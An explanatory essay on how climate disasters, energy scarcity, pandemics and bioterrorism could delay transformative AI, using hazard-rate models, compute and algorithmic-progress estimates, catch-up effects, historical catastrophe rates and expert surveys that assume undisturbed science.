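# How climate disasters, energy scarcity and bioterrorism could delay transformative technology

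## What a timeline forecast depends on

Climate disasters, energy scarcity and bioterrorism could delay transformative technology, meaning technology that remakes the economy and society. People who forecast such technology mostly leave these hazards out. They extrapolate from research and investment and assume, often without saying so, that no major disaster will interrupt the work before the forecast date. How much that assumption matters depends on how soon the technology would otherwise arrive and which of its inputs a disaster would cut off.

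Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. According to a video by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, *AI 2027*, a scenario by researchers led by Daniel Kokotajlo, opens with the claim that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the industrial revolution had. A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a technology arrives. A forecaster with a median of 2035 puts half the probability before that year and half after it, but two forecasters with the same median can still disagree widely about the next three years. A delay is how much later the technology arrives because of a disaster.

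Other technologies, such as fusion power, might also qualify as transformative. AI dominates the discussion partly because many forecasters expect it soon, and partly because a capable enough AI could do the research needed to develop the others. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has long described the plan this way: "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else" (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). On this view, delaying AI would also delay the technologies it would have sped up.

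### The inputs of AI progress

AI progress draws on chips, electricity, money, researchers and better algorithms. A disaster delays AI by interrupting one or more of these.

Chips provide compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The rate was roughly sixfold in 2023, during the surge after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. The industry depends on new deliveries because, at 2.5-fold growth a year, about 60% of the computing power in service is less than a year old if nobody retires old chips. Anything that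 stops a fab (a factory that makes computer chips), or the shipping that serves it, would therefore noticeably affect the supply of computing power within months.

The chips are also geographically concentrated. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is somewhat faster than the world's supply has grown, so the largest site holds a rising share of the total, and a single flood or grid failure could disable more of it. China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain, according to research cited in an October issue of the same newsletter (Stewart 2026).

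AI companies have little spare computing capacity to absorb a shortfall in chips. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimated that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Newer chips help because they run models more efficiently than their raw speed suggests. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) found that capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold while compute rose 2.6-fold. But if chip deliveries stopped, companies would have to choose between serving customers and training new models.

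Electricity is the input most directly exposed to climate and energy shocks. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says that AI compute worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state. A fuel shortage, a heatwave that strains the grid or a storm that brings down transmission lines would cut this power supply. Chips can't run without power, so a long blackout has the same effect on research as losing the chips, except that it ends when the power returns.

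Spending has grown about as steeply as the hardware. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The large technology companies that build most data centres are near the limit of what they can fund from income. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, issue shares or run down savings. A disaster could slow AI by causing a recession or a credit squeeze, even if it damaged no data centres.

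Researchers can fall ill, lose access to their laboratories or leave for more urgent work, and a pandemic could do all of this at once. But AI now does part of the research, and as it takes over more, progress becomes less vulnerable to sickness among people and more vulnerable to a loss of power or chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly building their own next versions. Outsiders cannot easily establish how much this speeds up the work. The evaluation group METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible readings.

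Algorithmic progress is improvement that lets the same compute achieve more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives two reasons why it matters so much: developers can put a better training method straight into their next training run, and the work is ordinary research and engineering, which AI may automate relatively early. Its pace is much harder to measure than chip sales. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability and fitted a simple relation:

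capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is the contribution of compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* from families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size, then calculated how fast *b* had risen among leading models. With *k* at 0.168 and *b* rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. This estimate is shaky because only three model families, all versions of LLaMA, had enough data, and their results ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold. An earlier estimate, used in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, was about threefold.

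A year without any growth in training compute would delay AI progress by roughly five to six months, based on estimates by Ho and colleagues. They estimate that leading models have gained about 0.55 units of capability a year and would gain about 0.3 from algorithms alone, so a year of frozen compute would leave models about 0.25 units short. Their range for algorithms alone is 0.1 to 0.5 units, which implies a delay of about ten months at the low end and one month at the high end. The true delay is probably longer, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips.

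### Expectations in late 2026

Most of the prominent forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, neither of which is quite the same as transformative AI. Hassabis said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, which points to 2028 or 2029. Earlier that year his estimate was three to five years, although Kanchwala notes that other outlets cite longer ranges. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He proposes a demanding test, in which a system trained only on what people knew up to 1911 would have to derive general relativity.

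Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, sets a lower bar with "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. His "full AGI" can also achieve exceptional feats such as new scientific theories. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* covers an interview in which Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034, somewhat later than Hassabis expects a roughly similar system.

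Others go further. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reports in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. Christiano's figure holds only if nothing slows the work down. A disaster might, and so might the limits that the leading laboratories are themselves discussing. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that each laboratory stop at common limits until it can understand and monitor its models better.

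Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. His median for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation between him and Kokotajlo. They differ mainly over the "software-only singularity", in which AI improves AI research so quickly, on a fixed pool of chips, that about ten years of progress takes six months. Erdil gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years and Kokotajlo more than 50%. If Kokotajlo is right, the chips already installed may be enough, in which case a disaster that stopped chip production would cause little delay. If Erdil is right, progress needs many more years of new chips, power stations and investment, and a disaster could disrupt any of these.

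Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that AI should be treated as a normal technology unless a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, intervenes. He doubts that any single laboratory result will suddenly transform the economy or put everyone out of work. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the economy. Even if Hassabis's system appears in 2028, firms and governments may need years to adopt it, and a disaster in those years could still delay the transformation.

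The recent record favours the shorter forecasts, with some allowance for optimism. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events), AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. What they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Multiplying Hassabis's two to three years by the same factor of one to three gives a range from 2028 to 2035, though errors in forecasts of months may not carry over to forecasts of years.

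### Slow hazards and near dates

A hazard that acts over decades can hardly delay something due in three years. If a disaster has a hazard rate, or chance per year, of 1%, the chance that it strikes at least once is about 3% over three years, 13% over fourteen years and 26% over thirty. The difference between short and long timelines is even larger for climate damage or oil depletion, because the danger grows with time.

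The slow hazards matter more when the short forecasts are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a forecaster puts 60% on transformative AI arriving in three years and 40% on it arriving in fourteen. With the same 1% hazard rate, the chance that the disaster comes first is about 7%, and roughly three quarters of that comes from the later date, even though the forecaster considers that date less likely. Someone with Erdil's median has more reason to study climate and energy than someone with Kokotajlo's, even if they agree on how dangerous the hazards are.

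Sudden shocks, by contrast, could fall within even a three-year window. A biological attack could happen in any year, and so could a break in fuel supplies like the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf. Whether such a shock delays a technology depends on how severely it disrupts the inputs needed to develop it.

### Halt, slowdown and loss of ground

A halt stops progress for a time, and then progress resumes at its old pace. If chip factories shut for six months and then pick up where they left off, the supply of chips stays six months behind schedule. AI would be delayed by less than six months if algorithms kept improving during the shutdown, and the delay could shrink if manufacturers worked through the backlog faster than usual.

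A slowdown is harder to notice and can cause a longer delay. If growth in chip sales fell from 2.5-fold to twofold a year, sales after three years would be eight times their starting level instead of almost sixteen. They would be about nine months behind, and the lag would grow for as long as the slower rate lasted. Expensive energy, more expensive credit or a long recession could each slow growth in this way without any single event being the obvious cause.

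Loss of ground means losing something already built or learned. How much this delays progress depends on whether the means of replacing it survive. Suppose a disaster destroyed half of all installed AI chips but spared the fabs. A stock of 100 units that would have grown to 250 in a year would instead reach 200, which is only about three months behind. Closing the fabs for a year would reduce the supply of compute more, even though no chips would be destroyed. Algorithms are harder to lose than hardware because papers, code and copies of models exist in many places.

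The worst case is collapse, a lasting loss of the large-scale industry, trade and government that advanced technology depends on. Surviving papers and code would be of little use until people had rebuilt the power grids and chip factories, and current growth rates are no guide to how long that would take.

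## How a disaster is entered in a forecast

The simplest way to put disasters into a forecast is to treat each one as a pause. Suppose a technology needs *T* years of undisturbed work, disasters strike at random at a rate of *r* per year, and each one stops the work for *D* years. If *N* disasters strike while the work is under way, the technology arrives after *T* + *N* × *D* years.

*N* follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how many independent random events fall in a given period, and its average is *r* × *T*. Two formulas follow:

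chance of at least one disaster = 1 − exp(−*rT*)

expected delay = *r* × *T* × *D*

The term exp(−*rT*) is the chance of getting through all *T* years without a disaster. The expected delay is the average number of disasters multiplied by the length of each pause. With a hazard rate of 1% and pauses of five years, the formulas give these results:

| Years of undisturbed work | Chance of at least one disaster | Chance of two or more | Expected delay |
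|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 0.04% | 2 months |
| 14 | 13% | 0.9% | 8 months |
| 30 | 26% | 4% | 18 months |

Three years is the long end of Hassabis's estimate for AGI, and fourteen years is Erdil's median for full automation. With three years of work to go, the technology arrives on time in 97% of futures and at least five years late in the other 3%. The expected delay of two months is an average over these futures. It is useful for comparing hazards, but it doesn't predict the delay in any one future.

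The risk of disasters moves the late tail of a forecast much further than the median, which often does not move at all. If disasters have a 1% chance of striking each year and each one delays the work by five years, no disaster strikes in 74% of thirty-year periods. A forecaster who knew that the work would take exactly thirty years would therefore leave the median at thirty years but move the 90th percentile to thirty-five. Real forecasters are also unsure how long the work will take, and slower work is exposed to disasters for longer. Each year of work adds an average of 0.05 years of delay. A forecaster might put a 10% chance on the work taking less than two years, 50% on less than ten and 90% on less than forty. The average delay is about a month for two years of work, six months for ten and two years for forty.

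Forecasters should consider how the phrasing of a question affects the weight it gives to disasters. Suppose the work takes thirty years and the question is whether the technology will arrive within thirty-three. A single disaster would delay it past that date, so the probability falls from 100% to 74%, even though the median arrival date has not changed. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, for example, ask whether disasters will push AGI beyond a fixed year, so a five-year delay can count as much as a fifty-year one.

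For several independent hazards, the expected delay is *T* multiplied by the sum of each hazard's *r* × *D*. A fuel shortage that strikes once a decade and delays work by one month adds about as much as a catastrophe that strikes once in a thousand years and delays work by eight years. Planners would treat the two very differently, because within thirty years the shortage is almost certain to happen and the catastrophe is very unlikely. The formula leaves out disasters that strike during a recovery. If each of those added another five years, the expected delay in the thirty-year case would rise from 18 months to 19.

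### When only one input is lost

Most disasters would cut off one input to AI development while people carried on with the others, so the delay *D* would be shorter than the disaster itself.

Suppose the world's stock of AI chips stops growing for a year but researchers continue to improve their algorithms. In a normal year, compute grows 2.5-fold and better algorithms make it six times as effective, so the two together give a fifteenfold gain. In the frozen year the gain is only sixfold. Because these gains multiply, the way to compare them is by their logarithms:

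share of a year lost = ln 2.5 / (ln 2.5 + ln 6) = 0.92 / 2.71 = 0.34

A year without hardware growth therefore causes a delay of about four months. The estimates by Ho and colleagues were higher, at five to six months, because they concern the compute used to train leading models. Their figures imply that this compute grew about 4.4-fold a year, faster than the world's supply of chips, so freezing it for a year causes a longer delay.

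The result depends on the pace of algorithmic progress, which researchers do not know well. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the threefold rate, a year without new chips would delay progress by five and a half months, and at the sixtyfold rate by just over two. Both figures rest on the assumption that algorithms would improve as fast without new chips as with them.

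### Can algorithms improve without new chips?

Anthropic's recent models offer some support for that assumption. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that, according to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records, which he credits to rapid algorithmic progress. Some of the gains came from reinforcement learning, a second stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

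Anthropic achieved this while its spending on compute was growing fourfold a year, so it could keep its training runs modest and still run more experiments every month to find better algorithms. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Anthropic's record is good evidence that AI can improve without larger training runs, but it is of little help in predicting progress in a year when no laboratory receives new chips.

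In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to measure how much compute researchers need to find better algorithms. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, used in the first stage of training, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper. About half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips and to the number of operations it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. A quarter needed hardly any operations because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, although testing them could require many chips at once.

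A halt in chip production would be much milder than Barnett's limits, since laboratories would keep the chips they already had. But Barnett counted only published experiments, and researchers use much of their compute on ideas that fail. The original papers also often leave out the larger tests that show whether an idea still works in a big model. The compute behind a typical innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and if that trend continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need about a thousand H100s.

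Other researchers have found that many algorithmic improvements are useful only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates for 2017 to 2023 to two changes: the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both help more as compute grows, so some of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may have resulted from the steady growth in compute. However, the 88% is an extrapolation from experiments, and it covers a period before reinforcement learning became as important as it is now.

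*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works out an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. If compute stopped growing, capabilities could keep rising only until the algorithms caught up with the available compute, and would then stagnate. The paper suggests that the effect might be less severe in practice, because researchers who expected a long shortage would look for algorithms that worked well in small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

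Tom Davidson, who studies the automation of AI research, thinks the problem is small. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he argues that the answer depends on how companies measure algorithmic progress, and he guesses that they measure it every few months. Compute grows little in that time, so most of the gain they measure must come from the algorithms. Companies have not published the data that would settle the question.

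At the other extreme, algorithms might improve only as fast as the compute for experiments grows. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, describe algorithmic progress with an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*A* is the quality of the algorithms, *E* is the compute available for experiments, β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ reflects how much extra experiments help. Over time, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*, so if compute grows half as fast, AI improves half as fast. A one-year freeze in compute would eventually set AI progress back a full year. Part of that loss would appear only after compute began growing again, because laboratories would still have less research compute than they would have had without the freeze.

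Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to METR's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. They used OpenAI's own forecasts of its spending, in which the growth of compute slows after about 2028. An AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than on the old trend. The harder milestone is delayed more because more of the work towards it falls in the years of slower growth. Whitfill and colleagues tested the model by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and found roughly the steady relation between compute and time horizon that it requires. They do not consider this decisive, as it covers only two families and the gains seemed to level off in the largest models. Their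 equation also leaves out researchers, human or artificial, so it rules out Kokotajlo's software-only singularity by assumption.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that falls between these extremes. It comes from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A disaster that halved the compute available for research would slow software progress by 27%, and one that halved the labour, for instance through illness, would slow it by 32%. If compute were frozen for a year while labour grew as before, algorithms would improve on average about 18% more slowly than usual, and the total loss would rise from four months to five and a half. The exponents are rough, but Tadepalli has a practical reason to include compute. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research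 to AI itself, but that share falls below half after accounting for the extra research compute Anthropic would have reason to add as its researchers became more productive.

Four to six months seems a reasonable estimate of the progress lost in a freeze of about a year. In a longer freeze, the loss would probably be a larger share of the freeze's length, because researchers would run out of ideas they could test on old chips. People who expect AI to take over AI research soon would choose a lower figure.

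### Anthropic's six-week delay

A pause can matter little if it affects only one stage of the work, as a voluntary delay in late 2026 shows. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the aim was to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

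The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, put this delay into its model of AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. About 95% of the delay disappears because Anthropic did not stop its research, and its staff could keep testing ideas and improving algorithms while they waited. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

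Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's result, since a delay can make one company fall behind its competitors while hardly changing when the technology arrives. A flood or fire at a single company's data centre would have the same effect.

A short delay has a much larger effect if it recurs with every new model. Anthropic has agreed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if this continued while AI took over more of the research, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. On the same estimates, a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone these milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively.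 Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same forecasting model and found that superintelligence would arrive 126 days later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day wait. The delay is longer than a single wait because each late model also slows work on the next one, but far shorter than all the waits combined because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

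These figures all come from one forecasting model, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them. They also describe a period in which AI does much of the research and new AI models come out in quick succession. A forecaster who expects slower progress would get different numbers, but stopping one stage would still have a different effect from stopping everything. A six-week blackout across the whole industry would still delay progress by about six weeks.

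### Catch-up growth

Progress may also run faster than normal after a disaster and recover part of the lost time. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe how this could happen after a voluntary limit on AI training. Researchers would keep discovering better algorithms during the limit without using them in large models. When the limit ended, companies could apply all the discoveries at once and return to nearly the old trend. This store of unused progress is commonly called an overhang. An overhang of compute can also form if companies move chips away from research and later move them back.

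A simple formula shows what catch-up does to a delay. Suppose *R* years of work remain when a disaster strikes, the work stops for *D* years, and it then proceeds at *g* times its normal pace until it has caught up. The final delay is

*D* − *R* × (1 − 1/*g*)

or zero if that is negative. Take a one-year halt followed by progress at 1.25 times the normal pace. If one year of work remained, the technology arrives almost ten months late. If three years remained, it arrives about five months late, and if five years remained, it arrives on time.

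Catch-up therefore shortens the expected delay more for distant technologies than for near ones. With a 1% hazard rate, five-year halts and work that runs 25% faster afterwards, the expected delay over thirty years of work falls from 18 months to about seven and a half. Over three years of work it barely changes, because a disaster would leave too little time to catch up before the original date. The 25% is only an illustration, and the true figure would depend on what the disaster left intact.

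A company that limits its own training keeps its chips, staff and data. After a pandemic or a war, it might have lost some of each, and its investors might have lost confidence too. Catch-up is most likely if the disaster interrupted deliveries or power but left factories standing, and least likely after a collapse.

Some new algorithmic ideas do not work without more compute, which makes a chip shortage more damaging at first. Some of those ideas would then become useful as soon as the chips arrived, offsetting some of the damage. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that researchers short of compute would have little reason to look for such ideas and no way to test them, so the overhang of unused ideas might be small.

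### Estimating hazard rates from history

A forecast needs the hazard rate of a disaster as well as the length of the delay it would cause. To estimate the hazard rate, forecasters usually begin with a reference class, a set of past events similar to the one they want to predict. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt does this for events that killed a large share of humanity. Steinhardt collected Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world population at the time.

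Eighty-five events killed at least 0.1% of the people then alive, and only three of these were natural disasters. Seventeen killed at least 1% in less than a decade: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven of the seventeen happened after 1500, which gives a rate of about 2% a year. Among these larger catastrophes, those that kill ten times as many people are about ten times rarer. Steinhardt therefore puts the rate for events that kill 10% of humanity at 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years.

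At these rates, the chance of an event that kills at least 1% of humanity is about 6% over three years and 45% over thirty. For an event that kills at least 10%, the chances are 0.6% and 6%. Eleven events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if the historical record were complete, a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 4% a year could plausibly have produced them.

The record is incomplete. Recorded catastrophes become more frequent in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even famines, which better farming should have made rarer. Steinhardt suspects this is because historians know more about recent centuries. If so, the older part of the record understates the rate.

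Some kinds of disaster have become less common since about 1960, so a forecast based on the average since 1500 could overstate today's risk. Steinhardt's longer list has nine famines in the first half of the twentieth century and one in the second. Major wars fell from five to one and epidemics from two to one, though COVID-19 followed. Steinhardt thinks that better food production and storage may have reduced famine permanently, but that the decline in major wars may depend on American dominance and could reverse. A forecaster could use only the past sixty years instead, but that period has very few events to count.

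It is also unclear whether exposure to disaster should be measured in calendar years. World output has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900, so if each doubling carried the same risk, catastrophes should be much more frequent now than in the past. Steinhardt sees no sign of this in the data but has not tested it in detail.

Steinhardt's figures are based on deaths, which is their main weakness for forecasting delays. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz would not qualify as a disaster by that measure, because a break in oil and gas supplies can close factories on several continents but kill few people directly. Conversely, a famine in a poor country could kill tens of millions and leave every chip factory running. Deliberate biological attack has few historical precedents, so forecasters need other evidence to estimate its rate. Steinhardt's figures are therefore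 most useful as a check. Anyone who puts the probability of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity in the next three years far above 0.6% should be able to explain what has changed.

### Disasters that cause one another

The Poisson formula holds only if disasters are independent, and many past catastrophes were not. Steinhardt cites a leading theory of the Black Death, in which a changing climate drove infected rodents towards populated parts of Asia. In Europe, the cold of the Little Ice Age had caused famines and left people weaker. In nineteenth-century China, famine caused unrest that started the Taiping Rebellion, and many of its victims died of hunger, drought and disease.

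Clustering makes delays rarer and longer. Suppose that disasters always came in pairs, but only half as often, so that each year had a 0.5% chance of a pair that delayed the work by ten years. The expected delay over thirty years of work would still be 18 months, but the chance of any delay would fall from 26% to 14%. A forecaster would have even less reason to worry about the median outcome, but more reason to worry about the worst cases.

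The total delay from linked disasters can be shorter or longer than the sum of their separate delays. If a storm cuts off a laboratory's power for the same six months in which it has no new chips, the laboratory loses roughly six months, not a year. The total can be longer than the sum if the second disaster removes what people need to recover from the first. Engineers can repair a damaged power grid fairly quickly if they have fuel, spare parts and healthy crews, but a pandemic during a fuel shortage could deprive them of all three.

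### Hazards that grow with AI

The formulas so far also use a constant hazard rate, but AI could itself make some disasters more likely. Steinhardt mentions that it could speed up the engineering of pathogens and cause political unrest by putting people out of work. It could also lower the risk by helping with famine and climate change or by making people richer. On balance, Steinhardt expects AI to raise the chance that a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years from 5% to 15%. This corresponds to an average hazard rate of about 0.65% a year, three times the historical rate.

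Short timelines are less safe if the hazard rate rises with AI's abilities than if it stays constant. Suppose the ordinary rate is 1% a year, and AI adds three percentage points a year in the last two years before it becomes transformative. With three years of work to go, this addition raises the chance of a disaster from 3% to about 9%. With thirty years to go, it raises the chance only from 26% to 30%. Faster progress reduces exposure to ordinary disasters, but not to the added risk of the last two years.

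A disaster in that period could also prolong the danger. If it stopped the development of new models but left existing ones in use, people would have access for longer to whatever had raised the risk. The extra time would help only if people used it to improve their defences.

Not all of Steinhardt's additional 10 points belong in a forecast of delays. They cover 25 years, and under most forecasts current in late 2026, transformative AI would arrive well within that time. A catastrophe caused by such an AI could not have delayed its arrival.

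## Forecasts that include or exclude disasters

Most published forecasts of advanced AI include no hazard rate for disasters. Many expert surveys explicitly exclude disasters by asking respondents to assume that nothing will interrupt science. One detailed forecast from 2023 includes disasters and gives advanced AI a very low probability, but mostly for other reasons.

### Surveys that assume undisturbed science

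In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about 550 people, most of them AI researchers, when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They told respondents to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The 170 who replied gave median answers of a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg had set a similar condition in a 2011 survey, which began "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress".

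AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, used Müller and Bostrom's wording of the assumption in its own surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its definition is stricter, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts also asked some respondents when machines would be able to take over every occupation, but left the assumption out of that question.

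| Survey | What machines can do | Respondents assumed no disruption | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Match human intelligence | Yes | 2050 |
| 2012–13 | Most professions | Yes | 2040 |
| 2016 | Every task | Yes | 2061 |
| 2022 | Every task | Yes | 2060 |
| 2023 | Every task | Yes | 2047 |
| 2022 | Every occupation | No | 2164 |
| 2023 | Every occupation | No | 2116 |

People often leave out the condition when they summarise the results. Müller and Bostrom omitted it from their own abstract. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, reported the 2016 result simply as a 50% chance within 45 years. AI Impacts later pointed out in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that this figure was conditional. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, repeated the dates from both surveys without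 the condition. They also mention no condition for their own 2018 survey, in which the median respondent expected AI to be able to do 99% of paid human tasks within fifty years.

A survey date that assumes no disruption is too early as a forecast of what will actually happen. To correct it, a forecaster has to add back the futures in which a disaster strikes:

chance of arrival = P(no disruption) × P(arrival if none) + P(disruption) × P(arrival despite it)

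The 2023 survey gives a 50% chance that the technology will exist by 2047. If major disruptions had a 1% chance of striking each year, the chance of avoiding them for those 24 years would be 79%. Even if every disruption delayed the technology past 2047, the chance of having it by then would fall only to 39%. The true figure would lie between 39% and 50%, because some disasters would cause only short delays and others would strike after the technology existed.

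This correction is hard to make with precision because the surveys never define "major negative disruption". One respondent might count a year-long fuel shortage as a major disruption and exclude it, while another might count only something like nuclear war, so that their forecast already allows for the shortage. Adjusting the second forecast for fuel shortages would count them twice.

The missing assumption probably explains little of the gap of almost seventy years between the dates forecast in 2023 for tasks and for occupations. Grace and colleagues mention it as one possible cause, but disasters that struck once a century and stopped work for five years would add about a year, on average, to a 24-year forecast. Other differences in wording had large effects. Respondents who named the year when there would be a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task put it 17 years away, while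 the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

Models of AI progress usually leave disasters out too. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model estimates when developers could afford enough compute to train transformative AI, and Davidson's model of AI takeoff adds AI's own contribution to research. Both use smooth trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, without random wars or pandemics. The AI Futures Project's model can include an interruption if someone enters it, as Lifland did with Anthropic's six-week delay, but it doesn't estimate the chance of an unexpected one.

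### Ten steps to 2043

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, estimated the effect of disasters in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), written for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. Their "transformative AGI" must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less, and must be in use on a large scale by 2043. This is a much higher bar than the usual definition of transformative AI.

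One forecast lists ten things that must all go right and gives the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have gone right. It also includes a rougher estimate for 2100.

| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 85% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | not needed |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
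| Enough chips and power | 46% | 99% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | 98% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

The 2043 estimate is low mainly because of the five technical steps, whose probabilities multiply to 1.06%. The five derailment steps multiply to 38%, which brings the total down to 0.4%. If the estimate left out the risks of war, pandemic and depression, it would still be only 0.67%.

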